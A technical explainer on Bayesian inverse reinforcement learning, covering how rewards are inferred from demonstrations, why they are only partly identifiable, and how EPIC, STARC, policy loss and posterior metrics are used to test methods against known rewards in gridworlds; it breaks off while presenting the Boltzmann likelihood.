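# Recovering rewards from demonstrations: exact and approximate Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning tested against known rewards

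## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and how the inference is tested

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from records of what it does. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Engineers have used IRL to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's flights, and to predict which routes taxi drivers will take. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes both applications.

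Different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, so *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed returning a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. Calculating that distribution takes a lot of computation, and much of the later work replaces part of the calculation with an approximation that takes less. To find out what these approximations lose, researchers test them in small artificial environments where they already know the true reward.

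### Markov decision processes and value iteration

Most of this research models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and discounting keeps it finite even if the process never ends. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

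An online textbook chapter, artint.info's *12.5 Decision Processes*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Each weekend, Sam is either healthy or sick and chooses to party or relax. Partying is always more fun at the time, but it makes Sam more likely to be sick the next weekend.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend | Optimal Q-value (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
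| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 95% | 35.10 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 70% | 35.71 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 50% | 23.81 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 10% | 22.00 |

The last column holds the optimal Q-values. Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. The value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q-value available there. The two depend on each other:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s'), with V*(s) = max Q*(s,a) over the actions a.

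Value iteration avoids the circularity by starting from any guess for V and applying the formula repeatedly. If both values start at zero, the first sweep counts only the immediate rewards, so partying looks best in both states and the values become 10 (healthy) and 2 (sick). On the second sweep, partying while healthy is worth 10 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 16.08, against 14.68 for relaxing. When Sam is sick, relaxing is now worth 4.8 and partying 4.24, so relaxing becomes the better action. With further sweeps, the values converge to 35.71 (healthy) and 23.81 (sick), and the optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

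Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Here 37 sweeps are enough to bring both values within 0.01 of the truth, and more sweeps would bring them closer. Policy iteration reaches the same result differently. It solves a set of linear equations for the value of the current policy, switches to any action that does better, and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. Both methods are exact planners, algorithms that compute the optimal Q-values of a known, finite MDP to any desired precision.

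### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In Ramachandran and Amir's restatement, the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* states the problem more loosely, requiring the sensory inputs only "if needed" and the model only "if available". The second qualification matters because some methods cannot run without a model. Control theorists had studied essentially the same question since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In 2000,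 Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave three algorithms and showed that many different rewards can make the same observed policy optimal.

In Sam's case, the learner would have every column of the table except reward and Q-value. It would also have the demonstrations, a list of recorded state-action pairs such as (healthy, party) and (sick, relax). The agent that produced them is called the demonstrator.

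Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator by training a policy directly on the recorded pairs. This takes less computation than inferring a reward, since it needs no planning and no model of the environment. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it still applies when circumstances change, whereas a policy may not. Suppose a flu season raises the risk of falling sick after a party from 30% to 50%. The copied policy still sends a healthy Sam to the party, and its value when Sam is healthy is 30.0. Someone who knew Sam's rewards could plan again with the new probabilities and find that a healthy Sam should now stay in, which raises that value to 32.81. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more practical case, in which drivers give demonstrations on a closed test track and the car must then cope with city streets. A cloned policy can fail badly after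 such a move. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) includes a worked comparison in which transferring a cloned policy directly to a new environment could produce behaviour with little meaning there.

The argument has a gap, though, because a wrong reward can still fit the original behaviour. A learner who inferred that healthy partying is worth 12 to Sam instead of 10 would predict the original behaviour perfectly. After the flu season, that learner would still recommend the party and do no better than the copy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that a recovered reward transfers to any transition probabilities if the demonstrations come from at least two experts whose environments differ enough. For a single expert, the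 guarantee covers only local changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same requirement and reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environment to collect the next one in.

We can also inspect a reward table to see how much Sam minds being sick, whereas a copied policy lists only what Sam does. Sometimes the goal is to learn that number. Ramachandran and Amir mention models of animal and human learning, and poker programs that exploit an opponent's fondness for certain hands. But inspection has the same weakness as transfer, because a table with 12 in it looks just as plausible as one with 10.

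Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every candidate reward. The learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward before any behaviour is observed. It also needs a model of the demonstrator, which gives the probability of each action under each reward. Multiplying each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the updated probability of each reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe this inference as inverting decision-making.

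Two candidate rewards for Sam are equally plausible at first and differ only in whether partying while healthy is worth 10 or 8. Partying is the better choice if it is worth 10, but relaxing is better if it is worth 8. If Sam picks the better action 70% of the time, the probability that a healthy Sam parties three weekends in a row is 0.343 under the first candidate and 0.027 under the second. Seeing this raises the learner's posterior for the first candidate from 50% to about 93%. A third candidate, in which healthy partying is worth 12, predicts exactly the same choices as the first, so under this crude model of Sam no number of weekends would separate them. Most Bayesian IRL work uses a finer model, Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. A rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better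 action.

### Testing against a known reward

With a real demonstrator nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers therefore build the demonstrator themselves, and the standard test goes like this:

1. Choose an environment and a reward, often at random. This is the true reward.
2. Solve the resulting MDP with an exact planner to get the optimal Q-values.
3. Simulate a demonstrator that acts on those Q-values, usually with some mistakes, and record its states and actions.
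4. Hide the reward. Give the method the demonstrations and whatever else it is entitled to, typically the transition probabilities and the discount factor.
5. Run the method and collect its estimate or its posterior.
6. Compare the inferred reward with the true one, or plan with the inferred reward and measure how much return the resulting policy loses under the true reward.

A method can do well in a single environment by luck, so careful tests repeat the procedure in many. Bajgar and colleagues used 100 random gridworlds of 8×8 squares. Each had a randomly drawn reward for every square and randomly placed terminal states, where an episode ends. For each gridworld, they generated five demonstrations of five steps each, with β = 2.

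The design goes back to the start of the Bayesian literature. Ramachandran and Amir drew random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and compared their method with Ng and Russell's on distance from the true reward and on return lost. Their simulated demonstrators did not follow the Boltzmann model that the method assumed. One was a learning agent that they stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, while the method assumed a uniform prior. Their method still did substantially better on both measures, which is mild evidence that it tolerates wrong assumptions, but a test like this cannot show how much of the remaining error the mismatch caused. Non-Bayesian work uses the same kind of test. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a 16×16 gridworld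 with a random true reward and scores a policy by its expected reward under it.

A gridworld is a board on which the agent moves up, down, left or right, often with some chance of slipping in another direction. The artint.info chapter has one with 100 squares. There are about 10^60 possible policies for it, but value iteration updates only 100 numbers per sweep. Gridworlds are popular in tests of inverse reinforcement learning mainly because an experimenter can solve thousands of them exactly, knows every transition probability, and can print the inferred reward next to the true one, square by square.

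The reward used in a test can be simple or complicated. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a grid where the method is given the rewards for the goal (+100) and an ordinary square (−1), and has to infer only the penalties for three obstacle types. It also includes an 8×8 grid in which every square has an independent random reward. The method then has to infer 64 values, and seeing the demonstrator cross one square reveals little about squares it never goes near. Real tasks usually fall between the two. For example, a driver who avoids one pedestrian presumably wants to avoid others as well, so behaviour around one is informative about the rest.

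Gridworld tests leave out many of the difficulties of inferring rewards from people. *IRL in General Environments* objects that typical algorithms assume a finite Markov environment and often do not specify which actions are available or how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions. In a gridworld, the experimenter settles both questions beforehand. The demonstrator is also a short program whose mistakes follow a formula. Results can be compared with the true reward only when someone knows it, which, as Arora and Doshi point out, confines this comparison to the development stage. A good gridworld score is best read as a necessary condition for working on people, because a method that cannot recover a reward when its assumptions hold and the dynamics are known gives little reason to expect that it would work on them.

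### Two meanings of "exact", and two yardsticks

The word "exact" has two meanings in this literature. Exact planning computes the optimal Q-values for one reward. The exact posterior is the distribution over all rewards that Bayes' rule gives for a stated prior and a stated model of the demonstrator. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a program could plan exactly for every reward it considers but consider too few rewards to describe the posterior properly.

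A sampler can also approach the exact posterior without solving a planning problem for each reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) compares two samplers, programs that draw rewards at random in proportion to their posterior probability. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original, plans as it samples, while the newer ValueWalk proposes Q-values and computes the corresponding reward. On a 3×3 gridworld with 50 recorded steps, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets of samples in any of the nine squares.

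The two samplers agreed, including on one square where the sign of the reward could not be determined from the data. The goal in the top right corner was worth +10, but the posterior there covered both positive and mildly negative values. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the 50 steps of behaviour were consistent with a demonstrator that headed there to gain a positive reward or one that did so to get away from squares with negative rewards.

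An approximate method can be compared with both the exact posterior and the true reward. Its distance from the exact posterior measures the error introduced by the approximation. Its distance from the true reward also includes error from what the demonstrations didn't reveal, which more computation can't remove. If the demonstrator behaves differently from the model, that adds further error, even to the exact posterior, which is exact only under the model's assumptions.

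In practice, researchers have to construct the exact posterior before they can use it as a reference. For a 16-state MDP, Ramachandran and Amir collected the generated rewards that had led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted their values for two states alongside their sampler's output. The two sets of points looked alike, though a plot of two states is weak evidence about all sixteen. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld as their reference.

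Their results show that the two measures can differ widely. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward, planning with the mean of the ValueWalk samples scored 75.4. It missed about a quarter of the achievable improvement even though there was almost no approximation error. The posterior's 90% credible intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, contained it for 88.8% of the states, so the posterior was not overconfident either. The shortfall came from having too little data, since five demonstrations of five steps can visit at most 25 of the 64 squares.

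Bajgar and colleagues also scored policies by their average return over the posterior, rather than their return under the true reward. The ValueWalk policy scored 112.1 (scores can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale), while the optimal policy for the true reward scored only 64.0. The latter passes through squares the demonstrator never visited, where the posterior gives significant probability to penalties that don't exist. Given only the demonstrations, it would have been right to avoid those squares.

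## Which rewards behaviour can reveal, and how error is measured

More demonstrations would narrow the posterior in the 8×8 gridworlds, but only up to a point. Many rewards predict the demonstrator's behaviour equally well, and a learner could not tell them apart even with unlimited demonstrations. An estimate can therefore be far from the true reward even when no method could have done better, and a good error measure has to allow for this.

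### What action frequencies determine

Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and the learner has watched for so long that simple counting gives the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. Under this model, π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)). Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking the logarithm gives

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = [ln π(a|s) − ln π(b|s)] / β.

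The frequencies therefore determine the differences between Q-values within each state, but not their overall level, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Equivalently, they determine the advantage A(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. With β = 1, a healthy Sam parties 65% of the time. The logarithm of 0.65/0.35 is 0.62, so relaxing has an advantage of −0.62.

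The inverse Bellman equation turns Q-values into a reward: R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s',a')]. Writing Q* as A + V gives

R(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

Any V is consistent with the data. Whatever number V(s) we choose for each state, the formula gives a reward R, and we can define Q = A + V. The best action in each state has A = 0, so the largest Q-value there is V(s), and Q therefore satisfies the Bellman equation for R. That equation has only one solution, so Q gives the optimal Q-values for R. A demonstrator pursuing R would have the same advantages and would choose actions with exactly the observed frequencies.

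Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward table has n × k entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. Sam's table has four entries, and behaviour fixes two combinations of them but no individual entry.

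Here are three rewards from Sam's family, each produced by a different choice of V. The last two columns show how often a healthy Sam parties if β = 1, first normally and then in the flu season, when the risk of getting sick from a party rises from 30% to 50%.

| Choice of V (healthy, sick) | Healthy, relax | Healthy, party | Sick, relax | Sick, party | Parties normally | Parties in flu season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
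| 35.71, 23.81 (true reward) | 7 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 65% | 28% |
| 0, 0 | −0.62 | 0 | 0 | −1.81 | 65% | 65% |
| 0, 20 | −1.42 | −4.80 | 12 | 3.79 | 65% | 94% |

Under the true reward, Sam parties despite the risk of falling ill, whereas under the reward in the bottom row, Sam dislikes parties and goes to them in order to fall ill. We cannot distinguish these two rewards from a record of ordinary weekends, however long. The middle row describes someone who cares only about the current weekend. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume such a demonstrator.

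A Bayesian learner still gets a posterior over V, but the prior determines its shape. If the prior treats the four rewards as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, it gives the short-sighted reward about 20 times the density of the true one, because the short-sighted reward has smaller entries. Both predict the same behaviour, so this ratio stays the same however many weekends the learner observes.

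The derivation also shows that any set of nonzero action frequencies fits some reward. If the learner allows a separate reward for every state-action pair, behaviour in one environment can never contradict the Boltzmann model.

Cao and colleagues derived their version for a slightly different demonstrator, which maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It also chooses actions by a softmax, but over "soft" Q-values that include the future bonuses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the same transformations of the reward remain undetermined under both models. But the two models generally give different families of rewards for the same action frequencies, so the learner still needs the right model.

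A perfect demonstrator reveals much less. If Sam always took the best action, the learner would know that this action has zero advantage and the others have negative advantages, but not how negative they are. Occasional mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how much worse they are than the best action. Even unlimited data reveal nothing about states that the demonstrator can never reach.

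### Potential shaping, constant shifts and scale

Moving from one member of the family to another is an instance of potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and change the reward to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along a trajectory because, after discounting, the γΦ(s') added on entering a state offsets the −Φ(s') added on leaving it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no action can change that. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In the formula for R above, shaping by Φ replaces V with V − Φ.

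The phrase "in every environment" applies when the potential depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Sam's table has one number per state and action, so its entries contain the expected potential at the normal 30% risk of sickness. When the risk rises to 50%, the entries stay the same, so the potentials no longer cancel and the three rewards lead to different predictions. If the bottom row instead added the potential based on whether Sam actually fell ill, it would agree with the true reward in the flu season too.

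Rewards that depend on the next state are ambiguous in another way. Partying while healthy could be worth 10 whatever happens, or 4 if Sam stays healthy and 24 if Sam falls sick. If the risk of falling sick is 30%, both rewards average 10 and produce the same behaviour, but if the risk is 50%, the second averages 14. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a change that preserves the average S'-redistribution. They proved that S'-redistribution can give a reward any expected value in a new environment, for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ there. This severely limits transfer, but only if the reward can vary with the next state.

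Adding a constant c to every reward is the simplest kind of shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that it corresponds to using the same potential everywhere, Φ = c/(γ − 1). In a process that never ends, this adds the same c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so it doesn't change how policies rank.

Terminal states change this. Suppose a robot in a room loses 1 for every step it stays and 1 for the step that takes it out of the door, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth −10 and leaving is worth −1, so the robot leaves. If we add 2 to every reward, staying is worth +10 and leaving is worth +1, so it stays. The robot receives the extra 2 at every step if it stays, but only once if it leaves. In terms of shaping, a terminal state has zero value under every candidate reward because no reward follows it. Its potential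 must therefore also be zero, which rules out a constant potential other than zero.

The fixed zero also ties the values of other states to a known number. With few demonstrations, a learner can still fail to tell whether the ending is pleasant or the alternative is unpleasant, as happened with the goal square in the 3×3 gridworld.

If β is unknown, the frequencies determine only the product of β and the advantages, not the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careful demonstrator with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences. Papers usually fix β in advance, which sets the scale by assumption.

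### When behaviour reveals more

The ambiguity shrinks if the reward depends on the state alone. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison between two actions:

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = γ (E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,b]).

Each observed difference is now direct evidence about V. If the actions vary enough in their effects to determine V up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same condition in terms of potentials, requiring any shaping that keeps the reward independent of the action to be a constant.

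The condition can fail in an ordinary gridworld. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard and every action moves the agent exactly one square, the agent always alternates between black and white. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one then changes no decision, so the learner cannot detect it. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, the alternation breaks and the reward becomes identifiable up to a constant.

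There may also be no state-only reward that explains the behaviour. Sam's better action when healthy makes sickness more likely, and the better action when sick makes health more likely. If the actions themselves carried no reward, the first choice would be better only if sickness were the more valuable state, and the second only if health were. The assumption that reward depends only on the state can therefore be tested, unlike the assumption of a full table with an entry for every state and action. Bajgar and colleagues' random gridworlds have one reward per square, which makes them easier in this respect than the general problem.

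A second environment helps with rewards that depend on the action too. If the reward stays the same while the transition probabilities change, each environment supplies its own equation for R, with its own advantages and its own unknown V:

A₁(s,a) + V₁(s) − γ E₁[V₁(s')] = A₂(s,a) + V₂(s) − γ E₂[V₂(s')].

This is a set of linear equations, one for every state and action, with two unknowns per state. Cao and colleagues proved that if the environments differ enough for the equations to determine V₁ up to a constant, then either the reward is identifiable up to a constant or no single reward fits both sets of behaviour. Their proof concerns the demonstrator with the unpredictability bonus, but the equations have the same form for a Boltzmann-rational one. The last column of the table suggests that one flu season is enough in Sam's case, because someone who parties 28% of the time in flu season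 isn't partying to get sick.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception in terms of reward shaping. Two environments fail to identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward.

When environments differ only slightly, the answer is technically unique but useless in practice. If flu raised the risk of sickness from 30% to 31% instead of to 50%, the same error in the estimated advantages would cause about 20 times as much error in the inferred gap between being healthy and being sick. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the equations' conditioning, which measures how strongly they amplify such errors.

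Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for a learner who can choose the environments. To identify a reward on d states to accuracy ε, it needs a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε). Their demonstrator acts optimally, so neither the scale of the reward nor its additive constant can be determined.

Two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors can play the same role as two environments, because they weigh the future differently. But the learner has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts in which every guess at the two discount factors led to a reward that reproduced the experts' behaviour and was unique up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new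 tasks, so finding a unique reward is not evidence that it is correct.

A deadline can help in a similar way. On the last step, the demonstrator's choices depend only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, while on earlier steps they also depend on what can still follow. Comparing behaviour at different distances from the deadline separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this case for deterministic environments with a reward that stays the same over time, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. In one deterministic case, where the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough. The learner needs many complete episodes because it must estimate a separate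 policy for each time step.

Results from 2025 and 2026 extend this picture, but the basic ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, even in much more general state and action spaces, the ambiguity consists exactly of potential shaping and reward changes in places the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting. Other work changes the goal. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one compatible reward by least squares, which gives "error" a definite meaning, and studies how fast an estimate approaches that reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately preserves how one player best responds to another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently independent transition probabilities across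 environments guarantee transfer, even if the reward itself is not fully identifiable. That guarantee may be enough for a user who only wants good behaviour in a new environment.

### Measuring the error in a single reward

The most obvious measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two reward tables. Some papers average over the entries or weight them by how often transitions occur. Policy loss, also known as expected value difference, measures behaviour instead. It takes the optimal policy for the inferred reward and subtracts that policy's expected return under the true reward from the best achievable return.

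The example of Sam's weekends shows how badly the two can disagree. The table compares three estimates with the true reward of (7, 10, 0, 2). The sickness-seeking reward is the one with V = (0, 20), and the other two estimates are wrong only about the reward for partying while healthy. Policy loss is calculated with Sam starting healthy. EPIC and STARC are other distances, explained below.

| Estimate | Euclidean distance | Policy loss | Policy loss in flu season | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
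|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness-seeking | 20.9 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Party worth 12 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.81 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Party worth 9 | 1.0 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The sickness-seeking reward is nearly 21 units from the true reward but leads to the same optimal policy. The reward that assigns 9 to a party is only 1 unit away, but its optimal policy keeps Sam at home when healthy, which lowers the value of the healthy state from 35.71 to 32.81.

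Euclidean distance can mislead even without shaping. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, a tiny reward and its negative are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The distance is most informative when the rewards have a fixed scale and the test environment makes them identifiable. Otherwise, the distance partly measures how closely the prior happened to match the true reward.

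Policy loss avoids these problems, and in a small MDP an exact planner can calculate it without error. In a larger MDP, a high loss may only mean that the planner failed to optimise a good reward. Gleave and colleagues make this criticism and also describe a false positive. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the policy loss is zero. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. Similarly, the two estimates with zero loss in normal weekends both fail in the flu-season column.

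Policy loss can also jump when the reward estimate changes slightly. If the estimate for partying while healthy is 9.19, the resulting policy is correct and the loss is zero. At 9.18 the policy switches and the loss is 2.90. Small numerical differences between two methods can therefore produce large differences in loss in a single environment, which is another reason to average over many. Results also depend on where the agent starts and how the planner breaks ties. An estimate of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so its policy loss could be anything from zero to the maximum.

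EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, was Gleave and colleagues' attempt to compare rewards directly while disregarding harmless transformations. The calculation has two steps. First, it replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γ R(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γ R(S,A,S')].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, the added averages cancel the potentials and the standard versions are identical. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling does not change the correlation, so equivalent rewards have distance 0. The maximum distance is 1, for opposite rewards.

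EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities. When every transition is covered, a distance of zero means that two rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics. The sickness-seeking reward has a distance of 0.98 because it matches the true reward only while the risk of sickness stays at 30%. Gleave and colleagues give a gridworld example in which one reward penalises falling off a cliff and the other only favours a path. The optimal policies are the same when moves are reliable but differ when the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

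A low EPIC distance limits the policy loss, but the limit can be loose. For example, the harmful "party worth 9" estimate has an EPIC distance of only 0.05. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that the limit scales with the size of the reward's entries, although the important quantity is how much of the achievable return a policy gives up. If the comparison leaves out the terminal state's zero reward, EPIC also treats a constant shift in the reward as harmless, even though such a shift kept the robot in its room.

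The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot that has to get round a wall to a goal. They built a reward, Mirage, that equals the true reward except near a rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Over transitions from random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than the 0.036 of a reward learned by regression. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.5 for the regression reward and −5.2 for the true one. Adding expert trajectories to the random ones raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. In a tabular MDP, the experimenter can cover every transition, which removes this risk.

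STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, builds the transition probabilities into the distance. One version fixes a policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and replaces each reward with

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γ V^π(S')],

where V^π is the value of following π under that reward. This is the advantage of each action relative to π, so both potential shaping and S'-redistribution drop out. The calculation then divides each result by its length, to remove scale, and takes the distance between the two.

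For the true reward and a random policy, the four numbers in Sam's case are −0.21, 0.21, 1.07 and −1.07. The sickness-seeking reward gives the same four numbers, so its distance from the true reward is 0. If a party is worth 9, the numbers are 0.21, −0.21, 0.93 and −0.93. The first two numbers, for a healthy Sam, have changed sign. After rescaling, the distance is 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 2.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of true reward from switching to any policy that scores at least as high as the previous one under the inferred reward. This is a stricter test than checking only the optimal policy, so the harmless "party worth 12" estimate is slightly further from the true reward than the harmful "party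 worth 9" estimate. The "party worth 12" estimate misranks some policies that an exact planner would never choose but a learner with an imperfect planner might.

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between reward distance and the loss between optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. DARD, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced to avoid judging rewards on unrealistic transitions, reached 0.782. These correlations are useful, but none is high enough for the distance to replace policy loss when an exact planner can compute it. In larger environments, the STARC distance also has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when the correct distance was 0.

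### Measuring the error in a posterior

All of these measures compare one reward with another, so applying them to a posterior requires first representing it by a single reward, such as its mean. That discards the information about uncertainty, which is the reason for using a Bayesian method. Bajgar and colleagues use several measures that keep this information.

The log density of the true reward is the logarithm of the posterior density at the true value, and higher is better. Suppose the true reward for a square is 10. A Gaussian posterior with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 scores −0.92. If the mean is 8, a standard deviation of 2 gives −2.11, while a standard deviation of 0.5 gives −8.23. Confident mistakes score so low that a few can dominate an average. An approximation can beat the exact posterior by luck on any single test, but the exact posterior has the best expected score when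 the true rewards are drawn from the prior and the demonstrators follow the assumed model. Scores depend on the units of the reward, and a sampling method needs an extra step to turn its samples into a density, which adds some error.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true reward falls inside a credible interval. For 90% intervals, it should be close to 90% when averaged over rewards drawn from the prior. A much lower figure means that the method is overconfident. But a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% coverage, so coverage needs to be read alongside a measure that favours precision, such as log density. Separate intervals for each state also miss how rewards depend on one another. Behaviour may determine a combination of two rewards while leaving each one uncertain, and a method could get both intervals right and the combination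 wrong.

The Wasserstein distance compares the approximate posterior with the exact one. Bajgar and colleagues use the version called W₁. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. An approximate posterior with the same shape as the exact one but shifted by 0.5 has a W₁ of 0.5. W₁ is also positive when the approximate posterior is centred correctly but too narrow, an error that comparing means would miss.

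The Wasserstein distance isolates the error due to approximation. Like Euclidean distance, however, it counts differences that don't affect behaviour, such as adding a constant to every reward in a process that never ends, as much as differences that do. The reference posterior also usually consists of samples, so a very small distance may be noise.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore also compare predicted behaviour. They check how often the demonstrator's real action probabilities fall inside the posterior's 90% intervals, and they measure the total variation distance between each method's predicted policy and the reference policy. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, so predictions of 65% and 55% for partying are 0.10 apart. Changes to the reward that leave behaviour in that environment unchanged affect neither measure. Like policy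 loss, however, both measures would miss the error in a posterior concentrated on the sickness-seeking reward, because it would predict Sam's ordinary weekends perfectly.

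## Bayesian inference with an exact planner inside the loop

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method draws samples from the posterior by moving step by step through the space of possible rewards. It spends more time on rewards that explain the demonstrations well. Calculating how well a reward explains them requires the optimal Q-values for that reward, so an exact planner has to run inside the sampling loop. Most later methods are attempts to remove the planner from that loop.

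### The Boltzmann likelihood

The method assumes that the demonstrator tries to maximise its total discounted reward and that its policy stays the same over time. The first assumption excludes agents that sometimes act at random to explore. The second makes the recorded actions independent given the reward, so the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor per action. Ramachandran and Amir also let the reward depend only on the state, both to avoid overfitting and because demonstrations usually carry little information about the value of individual actions.

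Each factor comes from the Boltzmann model. In the form that Bajgar and colleagues use, it is

P(a|s,R) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a')),

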